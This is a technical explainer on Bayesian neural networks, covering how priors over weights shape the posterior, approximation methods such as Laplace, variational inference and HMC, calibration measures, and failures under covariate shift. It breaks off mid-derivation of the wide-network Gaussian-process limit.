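# Bayesian posteriors over neural network weights: how priors shape them and when a Gaussian approximation is enough

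## What is a posterior over neural network weights, and why must it be approximated?

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, whereas an ordinary trained network has a single value for each weight. Bayes' rule gives this distribution by combining the training data with a prior, a distribution over the weights chosen before seeing any data. The result, called the posterior, favours weight settings that both fit the data and were reasonably probable under the prior. Predictions average over the whole posterior instead of relying on one setting, so they should become less confident where the data leave the answer open. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a network of useful size, so practitioners replace it with a simpler distribution, most often a Gaussian (the bell curve, extended to many dimensions). The quality of the predictions then depends on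 the choice of prior and on what the approximation loses.

### Weights, and the trouble with having only one set

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers in it. The input, say the pixels of a photograph, passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix, adds an offset to each result, and applies a simple nonlinear function $\phi$:

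$$h_{\text{next}} = \phi(W h + b).$$

The weights are the entries of $W$ and $b$ for all layers, including the entries of $b$, which are strictly called "biases". We write $w$ for the list of all the weights. Connecting a layer of 16 units to another layer of 16 takes 272 weights, and ResNet-18, a standard image classifier of modest size, has about 11 million.

Ordinary training looks for one $w$ that makes the outputs match the training examples, by changing the weights in small steps that reduce the error. Running this search from two different random starting points gives two different sets of weights (Valdenegro-Toro, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, 2026), which may fit the training data about equally well. The two networks will probably agree on a new input that resembles the training data, but they may disagree on an unfamiliar one, and someone with only one network can't detect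 this. *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Jospin, Laga and colleagues, 2020) gives this comparison as the main reason for using a Bayesian approach, which draws many plausible weight settings, runs them all on the same input, and treats agreement as low uncertainty and disagreement as high uncertainty.

### Bayes' rule for a network

Bayes' rule gives "plausible" an exact meaning. It needs two ingredients. The prior $p(w)$ is usually an isotropic Gaussian prior: every weight is independent of the others and normally distributed around zero with the same variance $\sigma_p^2$ (within a layer, where designers scale the variance to the layer's width). The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ assigns to the labels in the training set $D$. In classification the network outputs a probability for each class, and the likelihood is the product of the probabilities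 it gave to the correct classes. In regression, where the label is a number, the common assumption is that the label equals the network's output $f_w(x)$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Put together:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\,dw.$$

The left-hand side is the weight posterior. The denominator $p(D)$, called the evidence or marginal likelihood, is the likelihood averaged over the prior. It makes the posterior integrate to one.

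Few people care about the weights for their own sake. What they want is a forecast for a new input $x^*$, and that is the predictive distribution, the average of the network's outputs over the weight posterior:

$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y^* \mid x^*, w^{(s)}).$$

The approximation on the right uses $S$ weight settings $w^{(1)}, \dots, w^{(S)}$ drawn from the posterior. To compute it, one runs the network once with each setting and averages the outputs.

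The simplest example is a network with a single weight, $f_w(x) = wx$, a Gaussian prior on $w$ with mean 0 and variance 1, and Gaussian noise with variance 1. After one training example, with input $x = 1$ and label 2, the posterior for $w$ is a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 0.5. Its mean is halfway between the prior mean of 0 and the weight of 2 that fits the example exactly. The predictive distribution at a new input $x^*$ has mean $x^*$ and variance $0.5\,x^{*2} + 1$, so the variance is 1.5 at the training input, $x^* = 1$, and 51 far from it, at $x^* = 10$. Using only the most probable weight would give a variance of 1 at both inputs.

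### The most probable weights are what ordinary training finds

Ordinary training has a place inside this picture. Suppose one gives up on the whole posterior and asks only for its highest point, the MAP estimate (for "maximum a posteriori"). The evidence does not depend on $w$, so it drops out. Taking logarithms and flipping the sign turns the problem into minimising $-\log p(D \mid w) - \log p(w)$. With Gaussian noise and an isotropic Gaussian prior, and after multiplying through by $2\sigma^2$, this becomes

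$$\hat{w}_{\text{MAP}} = \arg\min_w \; \sum_i \big(y_i - f_w(x_i)\big)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_p^2}\,\lVert w \rVert^2.$$

The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights. Engineers have long used this penalty, calling it weight decay because in plain gradient descent it shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each step. Its strength is the ratio of the two variances, so a narrower prior means stronger decay. The same argument holds for classification, with cross-entropy loss as the first term. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) covers other priors. A Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian, yields a penalty on the weights' absolute values, and a completely flat prior yields no penalty.

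Anyone who trains with weight decay has already chosen a Gaussian prior, but that does not by itself make the training Bayesian inference. As Arbel and colleagues stress, the distinguishing step is averaging predictions over the posterior, which a MAP estimate skips. In the one-weight example, the MAP estimate equals the posterior mean of 1, but using it alone cuts the predictive variance at $x^* = 10$ from 51 to 1.

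### Uncertainty that data can reduce, and noise that stays

The variance in that example had two parts, model (or epistemic) uncertainty and data (or aleatoric) uncertainty. Valdenegro-Toro illustrates data uncertainty with a ruler. Repeated measurements of a table differ a little because the eye does not line up with the markings in quite the same way each time. Averaging many readings may give a precise estimate of the table's length, but the next reading will vary just as much as the last. His example of model uncertainty is a classifier trained on 100 pictures of dogs and one picture of a cat. It fails on many cats, and training it on more cat pictures would fix this.

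In a regression network the two simply add up:

$$\text{Var}(y^* \mid x^*, D) = \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}_{w \sim p(w \mid D)}\big(f_w(x^*)\big)}_{\text{doubt about the weights}}.$$

With 99 examples at $x = 1$, the posterior variance of the single weight falls from 0.5 to 0.01, and the predictive variance at $x^* = 10$ falls from 51 to 2. Of that 2, 1 is noise and 1 comes from the remaining uncertainty about the weight. More data would shrink the second part toward zero, but not the first. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, states that in general the posterior concentrates and model uncertainty vanishes with infinite data.

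The posterior covers only uncertainty about the weights of one chosen architecture under one chosen noise model. If no setting of the weights can represent the true relationship, more data will still make the posterior concentrate on the best approximation the network can represent, and the reported model uncertainty will go to zero. Valdenegro-Toro reasonably counts such misspecification as a form of model uncertainty, but a weight posterior does not measure it.

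### Why the exact answer is out of reach

The one-weight posterior had a formula because the output was linear in the weight and both the prior and the noise were Gaussian. In a real network, the weights of one layer multiply those of the next, with nonlinear functions in between, so the evidence integral no longer has a closed form.

Trying only ten values for each of the 272 weights (including biases) between two 16-unit layers would require $10^{272}$ passes through the training set. Drawing random settings from the prior and averaging their likelihoods also fails in practice, because almost every draw is an untrained network with a likelihood of practically zero. The integral depends on a tiny region of weight space that random draws will essentially never hit.

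The evidence cancels when one compares two weight settings, so it is easy to compute how much more probable one is than the other. The difficulty is finding where the probability lies in a space of millions of dimensions, which any average over the posterior requires. The posterior also has many peaks. Reordering the units within a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged. A network with three hidden layers of 16 units therefore has $(16!)^3$, or roughly $10^{40}$, copies of every peak, all equally probable under an isotropic Gaussian prior. These copies are harmless for prediction because they compute the same function. Arbel and colleagues also describe many local minima with nearly equal training loss. These matter more for prediction, because different minima can correspond to functions that agree on the training data but differ elsewhere.

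### Four ways to approximate it

The Laplace approximation centers a Gaussian on the MAP estimate, with a spread set by the curvature of the log posterior there. It needs only a network trained in the usual way and a manageable estimate of the curvature. David MacKay made the first extensive study of the method for neural networks. In *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992), he obtained error bars on weights and outputs, and used an estimate of the evidence to choose the strength of weight decay without a separate validation set. In a companion paper that year, *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks*, he argued that a classifier should average its outputs over the posterior, and found that this made them less extreme than the most probable network's outputs and improved performance.

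Variational inference approximates the posterior with a distribution from a simple family. It uses gradient descent to adjust that distribution's parameters to minimize its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the posterior, a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions. The evidence contributes only a constant to this divergence, so it doesn't have to be computed. The usual family is the mean-field Gaussian, which treats all weights as independent. Hinton and Van Camp proposed the first version for networks in 1993.

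Sampling methods don't assume that the posterior has a particular shape. They construct a random walk through weight space that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability, and keep some of the visited points as samples. The best known, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), uses the gradient to travel long distances between samples. Neal (1992), in *Bayesian Training of Backpropagation Networks by the Hybrid Monte Carlo Method*, showed that HMC was feasible for neural networks and could approximate the true predictive distribution arbitrarily closely, which a Gaussian cannot do in general. The objection to sampling has always been the amount of computation it needs. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, a paper that argues for sampling, say it now takes about as much computation as ordinary training. They collect results in which between 11 million and 218 million weights were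 sampled, the largest number being a subset of the weights in an 8-billion-weight language model.

Deep ensembles are the crudest of the four and among the hardest to outperform. They average the predictions of several networks trained from different random starts. Sommer and Rügamer call them a strong baseline but a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases.

### Measuring whether the probabilities are any good

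The exact posterior is not available for comparison, so researchers mostly judge an approximation by its predictions on test data. Accuracy, the share of correct answers, ignores confidence. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example that, of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Three measures are common, and *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark for Bayesian fine-tuning of language models, uses all of them alongside accuracy.

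- Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin.
- Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of $-\log p(\text{true label})$. Some authors flip the sign and report a log predictive density, for which higher is better.
- The Brier score is the average squared distance between the vector of predicted probabilities and the vector with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others.

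Lower is better for all three measures. Suppose three classifiers each label the same 100 pictures, half of them cats and half dogs. The first assigns probability 0.9 to its chosen answer every time and is right 70 times. The second makes the same choices but assigns them probability 0.7. The third ignores the pictures, chooses at random and assigns 0.5.

| Classifier | Confidence | Correct | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
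|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.9 | 70 of 100 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Same choices, calibrated | 0.7 | 70 of 100 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 50 of 100 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The coin toss has a perfect ECE but is useless. It also beats the overconfident classifier on NLL, even though that classifier gets 70 answers right, because confident mistakes raise NLL sharply. A wrong answer given at 0.9 scores 2.30, while a right one scores 0.11. NLL and the Brier score are "proper" scores, which means a forecaster does best on average by giving the true probabilities. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) sets out how every such score splits into a calibration error and a remainder called refinement, which reflects how well the forecasts separate the cases. In the table, the overconfident classifier's Brier score of 0.50 is 0.42 of refinement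 plus 0.08 of calibration error.

Real networks can resemble the first row. Guo and colleagues compared a small network of 1990s design with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The old network's average confidence matched its accuracy, while the deep one was more accurate but had an average confidence well above its accuracy. They also found that increasing weight decay, which corresponds to a narrower prior, kept improving calibration well past the setting that gave the best accuracy.

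Another weakness of ECE is that its value depends on how the bins are chosen. *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) uses 15 bins of equal width and recommends reading ECE together with the other two scores. It also warns that a method can be good at flagging out-of-distribution inputs, those unlike the training data, but badly calibrated on in-distribution ones, or the reverse.

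## When does the prior still decide the answer after the data are in?

In the one-weight example above, a single observation moved the estimate halfway from the prior mean to the value that fit the data. More observations would move it further, and enough of them usually make the prior irrelevant, with two exceptions. A prior that gives some values zero probability rules them out permanently. A weight, or a combination of weights, that has no effect on the training outputs keeps its prior however many training examples arrive. Large networks have many such combinations, and they can make predictions much worse when the inputs change after training.

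### Adding up precision

Gaussian arithmetic is easiest in terms of precision, which is one divided by the variance. Suppose that $n$ observations of a weight average $\bar{y}$, each with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and that the prior on the weight is Gaussian with mean $m_0$ and variance $\sigma_p^2$. The posterior is then Gaussian too, and its precision is the prior precision plus the data precision:

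$$\frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{post}}^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_p^2} + \frac{n}{\sigma^2}, \qquad m_{\text{post}} = \sigma_{\text{post}}^2\left(\frac{m_0}{\sigma_p^2} + \frac{n\,\bar{y}}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the data average, weighted by their precisions.

If 100 observations average 2 and the noise variance is 1, the data precision is 100. A prior with mean 0 and variance 1 has precision 1, so it counts as much as one extra observation of 0, and the posterior mean is 200/101, or about 1.98. A prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 has precision 100, so it counts as much as all the data, and the posterior mean is 1. A third prior has the same shape as the first up to 0.5 but gives no probability to values above 0.5.

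| Prior on the weight | Posterior mean, 100 observations | Posterior mean, 10,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 1.98 | 1.9998 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.98 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1, cut off above 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.4999 |

The data eventually outweigh the narrow Gaussian prior, but it takes 10,000 observations to move the estimate as far as 100 observations move it under the wide prior. Under the cut-off prior, no amount of data moves the estimate that far.

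In a deep network the posterior is not Gaussian and the formula fails. But the log posterior is still the log likelihood plus the log prior, up to a constant, so their curvatures add at every weight setting.

### Zero probability stays zero

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so wherever the prior is zero the posterior is zero too, whatever the likelihood. In the last row of the table, the posterior concentrates at the 0.5 boundary and narrows as data arrive, so the answer stays wrong while its uncertainty shrinks. The statistician Dennis Lindley coined the name Cromwell's rule for the advice to reserve probabilities of 0 and 1 for logical falsehoods and truths.

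A Gaussian prior on the weights obeys this rule because its density is positive everywhere, but the architecture may break it. Linear regression, an example that Arbel and colleagues use, assumes a straight-line relationship, which gives every curve zero prior probability. Ruling out certain weights doesn't necessarily rule out any particular function. If a network's weights must lie between −1 and 1, a single hidden unit can't produce a slope of 3, but three units side by side can. Zero prior probability is useful when someone knows that a function must, say, never decrease, and there are methods for imposing such constraints on a network. But if someone rules out a function by accident, no later evidence will expose the mistake from inside the model.

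### When prior and data conflict

After 100 observations, the narrow Gaussian prior gives a posterior with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.07, so the model is confident that the weight is near 1. But 1 is ten standard deviations from the centre of the prior and ten standard errors below the data average, which has a standard error of 0.1. Gagnon (2021), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, calls this an undesirable compromise, consistent with neither source of information. The posterior's width does not reveal this conflict, because $\bar{y}$ does not appear in the precision formula. Data averaging 0, the prior mean, would have produced the same standard deviation.

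The Gaussian's thin tails cause this. Its density falls off so fast that the posterior favours a compromise between the prior and the data over values far from the centre of either. A Student-t prior is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails. With four degrees of freedom and the same scale of 0.1, it instead puts the peak of the posterior at about 1.975. Gagnon shows that a Student-t prior discards the conflicting information only partially as the conflict grows, while a prior with still heavier, log-Pareto tails discards it completely. Neither works when the prior's centre is only slightly wrong but its scale is extremely small, and for that case Gagnon proposes a density whose tails stay constant.

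A simpler fix is to use a mixture prior. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019), which describes software for carrying evidence from earlier studies into a new one, suggests adding a weakly informative component to the prior. The weight on that component is the prior probability that the earlier evidence is irrelevant. In the running example, suppose the prior puts 99% on the narrow Gaussian and 1% on the wide one. If the data average 2, the wide component gets almost all the posterior probability and the posterior mean is 1.98. If the data average 0, the narrow component keeps more than 99.8% of the posterior probability, so the mixture barely changes the posterior when the narrow prior was right.

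All this assumes that the data deserve more trust than the prior. Gagnon states this assumption and admits that it is strong. If some examples are mislabelled, the prior might be right.

A neural network's prior can also conflict with the data. According to *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), practitioners usually choose isotropic Gaussian priors to keep the computation tractable, not because they believe them, and a prior that is too narrow yields a posterior that severely underfits the training data.

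### Directions the data do not inform

Suppose the model is $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, each weight has an independent Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the second input is 0 in every training example. Then $w_2 x_2$ is always 0 in training, so $w_2$ drops out of the likelihood and its posterior equals its prior, however many examples there are. At the new input $(0, 3)$, the model's output is $3w_2$, which has variance $3^2 \times 1 = 9$, the same as before training. At $(1, 0)$, after 100 examples with $x_1 = 1$, the output has a variance of about 0.01. These figures exclude the label noise, which has variance 1.

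The matrix version of the precision formula covers the general case:

$$\Sigma_{\text{post}}^{-1} = \frac{1}{\sigma_p^2} I + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^\top .$$

Each example adds precision only along its own direction $x_i$. A direction at right angles to every example gets nothing.

Such a direction can involve several weights at once. Suppose the two inputs come from sensors that always agreed during training, and that 100 examples at $(1, 1)$ average 2. The data determine the sum $w_1 + w_2$, which has posterior mean 1.99 and variance 0.01, while the difference $w_1 - w_2$ keeps its prior variance of 2. The predictions are precise as long as the sensors agree, but if one breaks and the input is $(1, -1)$, the output variance is 2. This is hard to see from the individual weights, because each has a posterior variance of about 0.5, which looks as if the data had half determined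 both of them.

Inputs that barely vary are nearly as uninformative as constant ones. If $x_2$ is always either 0.01 or −0.01, each example adds a precision of 0.0001 to $w_2$, so it takes 10,000 examples just to match the prior's precision. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025) gives a logistic regression example with the same problem. One covariate barely varies, so its effect is almost indistinguishable from the intercept, and the posterior allows both low and high values for its coefficient.

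A linear model with more weights than examples must have uninformed directions, because $n$ examples can add precision along at most $n$ directions. Something similar holds for a network near any given weight setting. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, produces one output per class for each photograph, or 500,000 in total. Small changes to its 11 million weights can alter those outputs in at most 500,000 independent ways, so more than ten million independent directions in weight space leave the outputs unchanged to first order. Arbel and colleagues point out that a two-layer network with more weights than training examples can represent any labelling of them, and that infinitely many general rules fit any finite sample, so choosing among those rules requires a preference that does not come from the data.

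Moving along many of these directions is harmless because it doesn't change the function. Moving along others changes the outputs only away from the training data, and there the forecast depends on the prior. The data still affect the weights of a large network, though. In *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026), weights in the middle layers individually looked much like their priors, but the posterior had an intricate correlation structure.

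### Why exact averaging can fail on shifted inputs

The images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, have black corners. A black pixel has the value 0, so the first-layer weights attached to a corner pixel behave like $w_2$. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) proved in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that the posterior for such a weight equals its prior if the prior treats it as independent of the other weights. They extended the result to any fixed linear relationship among the inputs, and to convolutional layers, where the relationship has to hold within the small patches that each filter covers.

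In MAP estimation, weight decay drives the weights on the corner pixels to zero, the peak of the prior, because nothing in the data pulls them away from it. The trained network therefore ignores the corners. In a sample from the posterior, these weights are random, so when noise makes the corner pixels nonzero at test time, the sampled network multiplies the pixel values by them and passes the result on.

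In a linear model, the random contributions average to zero because the weights do, so they increase the forecast's variance but leave its mean unchanged, as at $(0, 3)$. With a nonlinear unit, they no longer cancel. If a hidden unit computes $\max(0, 3w)$ and $w$ has a standard Gaussian distribution, its average output is about 1.2 instead of 0. Izmailov and colleagues also proved, for priors with bounded support on the other weights, that the class predicted by almost any given sampled network stops depending on the rest of the image once a formerly dead input is large enough.

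Their experiments used HMC, so that faults in the approximation would not muddy the comparison. On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer network sampled in this way was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than the MAP estimate on clean test images. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images it reached 44% accuracy, against 69% for MAP. For a small fully connected network on MNIST they report these accuracies, in per cent:

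| Test images | MAP estimate | HMC | Mean-field Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5 | 98.2 | 97.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6 | 43.2 | 62.5 |
| Motion blur | 86.7 | 82.1 | 82.2 |
| Changed scale | 77.6 | 69.5 | 70.5 |
| Brightness | 50.6 | 22.3 | 68.9 |
| Stripe | 34.1 | 34.8 | 47.7 |
| Edges only | 68.0 | 63.3 | 70.0 |

A mean-field Gaussian outperforms a more accurate approximation of the posterior on almost every corruption. It treats weights as independent, so it generally can't reproduce a prior that persists along a combination of several weights, though it does reproduce the prior on the weights of a single dead pixel. Deep ensembles also avoid retaining the prior along such combinations, because they average networks that are each close to a MAP estimate.

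Further checks support the proposed mechanism. When the researchers projected the sampled first-layer weights onto the directions in which MNIST images hardly vary, the distribution almost exactly matched the prior. When they added noise to the test images along only the 50 least variable directions, HMC's accuracy fell while MAP's barely changed. Noise along the 50 most variable directions affected both about equally. Small training sets should cause the same problem, because a few examples provide little information about many directions. With 50 MNIST training images, HMC reached 53.4% accuracy against 66.4% for MAP, and with 1,000 images both reached about 90%.

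Wide uncertainty on an unfamiliar input is what people want from a Bayesian method, so the two-weight model was arguably right to report a variance of 9. Izmailov and colleagues reply that the corrupted images are still easy to recognise, so a good method should not be so uncertain about them. Their reply is convincing for images, but it implies that the prior is at fault, not the averaging. Anyone who has seen handwritten digits would guess that the corners are irrelevant, but an isotropic Gaussian prior gives the weights on corner pixels the same distribution as those on central pixels.

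### A prior for directions that never varied

The remedy that Izmailov and colleagues propose writes this guess into the first layer. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the training inputs, shifted to have mean zero. Their "EmpCov" prior for the first-layer weights is

$$p(w^{1}) = \mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha \Sigma + \epsilon I),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. Along a direction in which the inputs vary a lot, the weights have a wide prior. Along a direction in which they never vary, the prior variance is only $\epsilon$. In the two-weight example with $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the output variance at $(0, 3)$ drops from 9 to 0.0009. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels.

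On MNIST with a convolutional network, the EmpCov prior raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%, and under impulse noise from 90.7% to 96.5%. It did little for brightness and fog, which shift the whole image by a constant. A convolutional filter turns a constant shift into one proportional to the sum of its weights, so Izmailov and colleagues tried a second prior that pushes this sum towards zero. It greatly improved accuracy on both corruptions. Heavy-tailed priors on individual weights did not solve the problem. They help when the prior and the data conflict, but no conflict exists in directions where the data don't constrain the weights.

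EmpCov assumes that inputs which never varied in training are irrelevant. Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, point out that an older proposal, Zellner's g-prior, makes the opposite assumption. It gives larger weights to low-variance directions, so that every direction has a comparable effect on the output. They suspect that EmpCov suits images, and that the g-prior suits data whose informative inputs have very different scales. If $x_2$ in the two-weight model were a drug dose that no training patient had received, the variance of 0.0009 would be dangerously small.

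EmpCov's assumption can also fail on images. Izmailov and colleagues built a version of MNIST in which ten pixels revealed the class during training but not at test time. Those pixels varied a lot, so EmpCov gave them large weights, and the fully connected network's accuracy fell from 90.8% under the ordinary Gaussian prior to 87.0%.

Even where EmpCov helps, it only brings Bayesian averaging roughly level with deep ensembles. Wang and Aitchison did better without changing the prior. Their method, ShiftMatch, transforms the features of the test images so that their mean and spatial correlations match those of the training images, and it can reuse existing HMC samples. At the highest level of corruption on CIFAR-10, it improved the Bayesian network by 24.6% and ensembles by 12.4%, and the Bayesian network outperformed plain ensembles. To estimate the correlations, however, ShiftMatch needs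 a batch of corrupted test images, which the methods it beat did not have.

Slavutsky and Blei change the prior in a third way, by letting it depend on the new input as well as the training inputs. Unlike an ordinary posterior, which stays the same whatever the new input is, theirs spreads out when the training data did not prepare the model for that input. They report better accuracy and calibration under distribution shift than existing methods. The drawbacks are that the prior changes with every new input and that an extra network must learn to produce the matching approximate posterior.

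### What more data guarantees

By contrast, Kong and Kim (2025) proved in *Posterior Concentrations of Fully-Connected Bayesian Neural Networks with General Priors* that the posterior concentrates around the true function as data accumulate, under Gaussian priors and many others. Earlier proofs covered only sparse or heavy-tailed priors, even though nearly everyone uses Gaussian ones.

For regression, the labels must equal a true function $f_0$ of $d$ bounded inputs plus Gaussian noise. The true function must be bounded and have smoothness $\beta$, roughly the number of derivatives it has. The network must be fully connected with ReLU or leaky-ReLU units, with its output cut off at the known bound on $f_0$ and its size growing at a set rate with the number of examples $n$. The noise variance has its own prior, which must meet mild conditions. For every $\kappa$, the prior density on the $T$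 weights must be at least $\delta_\kappa^T$ wherever all weights lie between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$, where $\delta_\kappa$ is a positive constant that is the same for networks of all sizes. For independent standard Gaussians and $\kappa = 1$, $\delta_1$ can be 0.24, about the height of the bell curve at 1. A uniform prior on the interval from −1 to 1 fails the condition because it is zero outside that interval.

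Under these conditions the posterior probability of functions further from $f_0$ than a slowly growing multiple of

$$\varepsilon_n = n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)} \log^{\gamma} n, \qquad \gamma > 2,$$

goes to zero. Apart from the logarithm, no method can achieve a better rate over all functions of that smoothness.

The proof requires the prior to put probability of at least about $e^{-n\varepsilon_n^2}$ near the truth. A network of the prescribed size has about $n\varepsilon_n^2$ weights, ignoring logarithms, and under the condition on the prior each weight lowers this probability by only a constant factor, so the prior meets the requirement. Kong and Kim first had to show that a fully connected network can approximate any smooth function with weights below a fixed bound. Earlier constructions without sparsity needed ever larger weights, and a Gaussian prior gives those far too little probability.

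The rate can be very slow. With smoothness 2 and ten inputs, the exponent is 1/7, so halving the error takes about 128 times as much data. If the true function is built up from simpler functions of two inputs each, with the same smoothness, the exponent is 1/3 and eight times as much data is enough. Kong and Kim prove that the faster rate holds for such functions, and that a suitable prior on the network's width removes the need to know the smoothness in advance.

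The theorem doesn't cover the corrupted digits, because it measures distance as an average over the distribution that produced the training inputs, and corrupted images lie off that distribution. The same is true of the point $(0, 3)$ in the two-weight example. The training distribution there lies entirely on the line $x_2 = 0$, so the average error can shrink to zero while the variance at $(0, 3)$ stays at 9.

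The theorem also assumes that the number of weights grows more slowly than the number of examples, which is the reverse of the usual situation in deep learning. The constant $\delta_\kappa$ cannot depend on the network's size, which excludes the common practice of shrinking the prior variance as layers get wider. Concentration may still hold in both cases, but this proof doesn't cover them.

The data can determine the function without determining the weights. With ReLU units, doubling the weights and biases of one layer and halving the next layer's weights leaves the function unchanged. Take the network $w_2 \max(0, w_1 x)$ with positive weights, and let the true slope for positive $x$ be 3. The settings $(1, 3)$, $(2, 1.5)$ and $(6, 0.5)$ all give this slope, as does every other point on the curve $w_1 w_2 = 3$. More data concentrate the posterior around that curve, but only the prior favours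 some points on it over others. An isotropic Gaussian prior favours the point nearest the origin, where both weights equal $\sqrt{3}$. Unlike in the corner pixels, the prior's lasting influence here is harmless, because every point on the curve gives the same prediction at every input.

Kong and Kim say that they have not proved anything about uncertainty. A posterior can converge to the true function while its error bars are too narrow at every sample size, so the theorem does not guarantee that a 90% interval will contain the truth 90% of the time.

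## What does the default Gaussian prior over weights assume about functions?

The isotropic Gaussian prior is the default partly because it makes computation tractable and partly because choosing a distribution for a huge number of interacting weights is hard. Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026) observe in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* that most applications therefore use the simplest one available, which people regard as uninformative. It assumes little about any single weight, but the network turns it into a distribution over functions that can be quite specific. Neal (1994) wrote in *Priors for Infinite Networks* that a prior on the weights "lacks any direct meaning" and that only the prior it implies over functions matters.

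Independent Gaussian priors on weights can give a non-Gaussian prior over functions, even in a network with only two weights. Let $f(x) = w_2 w_1 x$, with an independent standard Gaussian prior on each weight. The slope $w_1 w_2$ is a product of two Gaussians, which is not Gaussian. It lies within 0.1 of zero 22% of the time, against 8% for a standard Gaussian, and it exceeds 3 in size 2% of the time, against 0.3%. So this prior produces more nearly flat functions, and more very steep ones, than a standard Gaussian prior on the slope would. The pattern is stronger in products of more weights. *Leveraging tails for adaptation* (2026), a theoretical paper on heavy-tailed priors, cites several proofs that deep networks with Gaussian weights have heavy-tailed outputs.

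### Drawing functions from the prior

The prior over functions rarely has a formula, but sampling from it takes little compute. One draws a complete set of weights from the prior, runs the network on a grid of inputs, plots the resulting curve and repeats. This needs no data or training. Each draw is in effect an untrained network, because random initialisation uses much the same distributions. However, Valdenegro-Toro explains that an initialiser only sets the starting values, and training can then take the weights anywhere, whereas a prior continues to constrain them.

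In a 2022 talk, *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Neal showed functions drawn from networks with one input and 1,000 hidden units. The curves were gentle when the weights into the hidden units had a standard deviation of 1, and much wigglier when it was 5. In *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020), Tran, Rossi and colleagues sampled functions from tanh networks of 2, 4 and 8 layers with a standard Gaussian prior on each weight. The functions flattened towards horizontal lines as depth increased. Someone who chose eight layers for flexibility would therefore start with a prior that strongly favours functions whose output hardly depends on the input.

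A prior predictive check goes further and simulates whole data sets, including labels, to see whether they look plausible. For example, if a two-class classifier has 100 hidden units whose squared outputs average 1, and each weight into the final output has a prior variance of 1, then the final output has a variance of about 100. A logistic function converts this output into a probability. In about 65% of draws from this prior, the untrained network gives one class a probability above 99% for a given picture. With 10,000 hidden units, this happens in 96% of draws. If the weight variance is one divided by the number of hidden units, it almost never happens.

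*Graph Structure Learning with Interpretable Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) gives a practical example with a network that predicts which nodes of a graph are connected. Of 10,000 data sets simulated from the first prior, only 4% had at least three quarters of the possible connections. Dense graphs were plausible in that application, so the researchers changed the prior, which raised the share to about 12%. They checked by eye that the new simulations covered every density.

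We can't plot a function of 3,000 pixels, but we can compute how strongly its outputs for two images are correlated under the prior. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) does this for images and perturbed copies of them.

### Why a wide network becomes a Gaussian process

For very wide networks there is a formula after all. Neal derived it for a network with one hidden layer of $H$ units:

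$$f(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{H} v_j\,h_j(x), \qquad h_j(x) = \phi(u_j^\top x + a_j).$$

All the weights have independent Gaussian priors with mean zero. For a fixed input $x$, the terms $v_j h_j(x)$ are independent, because no two hidden units share a weight, and identically distributed. Each has mean zero, because $v_j$ has mean zero and is independent of $h_j(x)$. Each has variance $\sigma_v^2\,\mathbb{E}[h_j(x)^2]$, which is finite for bounded nonlinearities such as tanh and for common unbounded ones such as ReLU, $\phi(z) = \max(0, z)$.

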